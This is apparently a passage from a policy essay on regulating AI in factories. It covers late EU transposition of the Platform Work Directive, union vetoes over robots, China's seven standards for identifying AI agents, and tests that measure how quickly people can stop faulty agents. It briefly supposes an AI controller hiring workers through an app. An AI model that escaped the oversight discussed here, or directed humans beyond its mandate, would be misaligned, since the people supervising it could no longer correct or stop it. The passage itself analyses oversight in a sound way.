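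The Directive does not cover ordinary employees at Amazon's packing stations or in the pump maker's plant. It would matter more if an AI controller used an app to hire people for repairs its robots couldn't do, much like the unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces that Cotra describes.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Human Rights Watch reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four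 EU countries met the deadline*, 2026).

The Commission can take governments to court if they are late implementing a directive. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. The state pays the penalty, and the platforms keep their old systems until national law changes.

Collective bargaining can give workers' representatives a veto, whereas consultation only lets them be heard. A union at the pump maker could demand that no robot join a line without the union's written approval, that every shift include enough people to run the line by hand, and that nobody lose pay for pressing a stop button. The Machinery Regulation does not cover staffing or pay, because it governs how manufacturers build machines.

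The union enforces such an agreement by striking, which takes days or weeks to organise, and the workers lose wages and the company loses orders. The threat of a strike also weakens as robots take over the work, so the union should bargain before they arrive. Even a good agreement wouldn't bind the pump maker's rivals unless the union negotiated for the whole industry.

### China's standards and tests for industrial agents

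China's approach focuses on AI agents, though most of the available accounts come from state media. In December 2026, an official of the industry ministry said that more than 30 percent of the country's larger manufacturers use AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The figure does not show how many of them let AI control anything.

In July 2026 China released seven national standards for connecting AI agents across platforms, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a report for the state-run news service ECNS. The standards cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, finding agents in other domains, collaboration and tool use. At the launch, agents in key industries received more than 2,000 traceable codes.

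Such codes would help investigators find out which agent gave a bad command, as CISA's separate log identities would. If machines checked the code before obeying, an authority could also block an agent quickly by withdrawing its code. The seven areas do not include stopping an agent, although the rules on identity management might cover it. The standards also give agents from different makers a common way to find each other and work together, which is the opposite of what Domin planned in *R.U.R.* This could let mistakes spread between companies.

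Testing is at an earlier stage. A conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 December 2026 included a forum on how industrial agents connect and work together and how to test their reliability, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026). Treating these subjects together makes sense because a test of a single agent would miss failures like the pump maker's blocked aisle. A more useful test would link the agents of several companies, let one sensor drift as RISE did, and measure how long people take to notice the fault and stop every agent that has acted on it.
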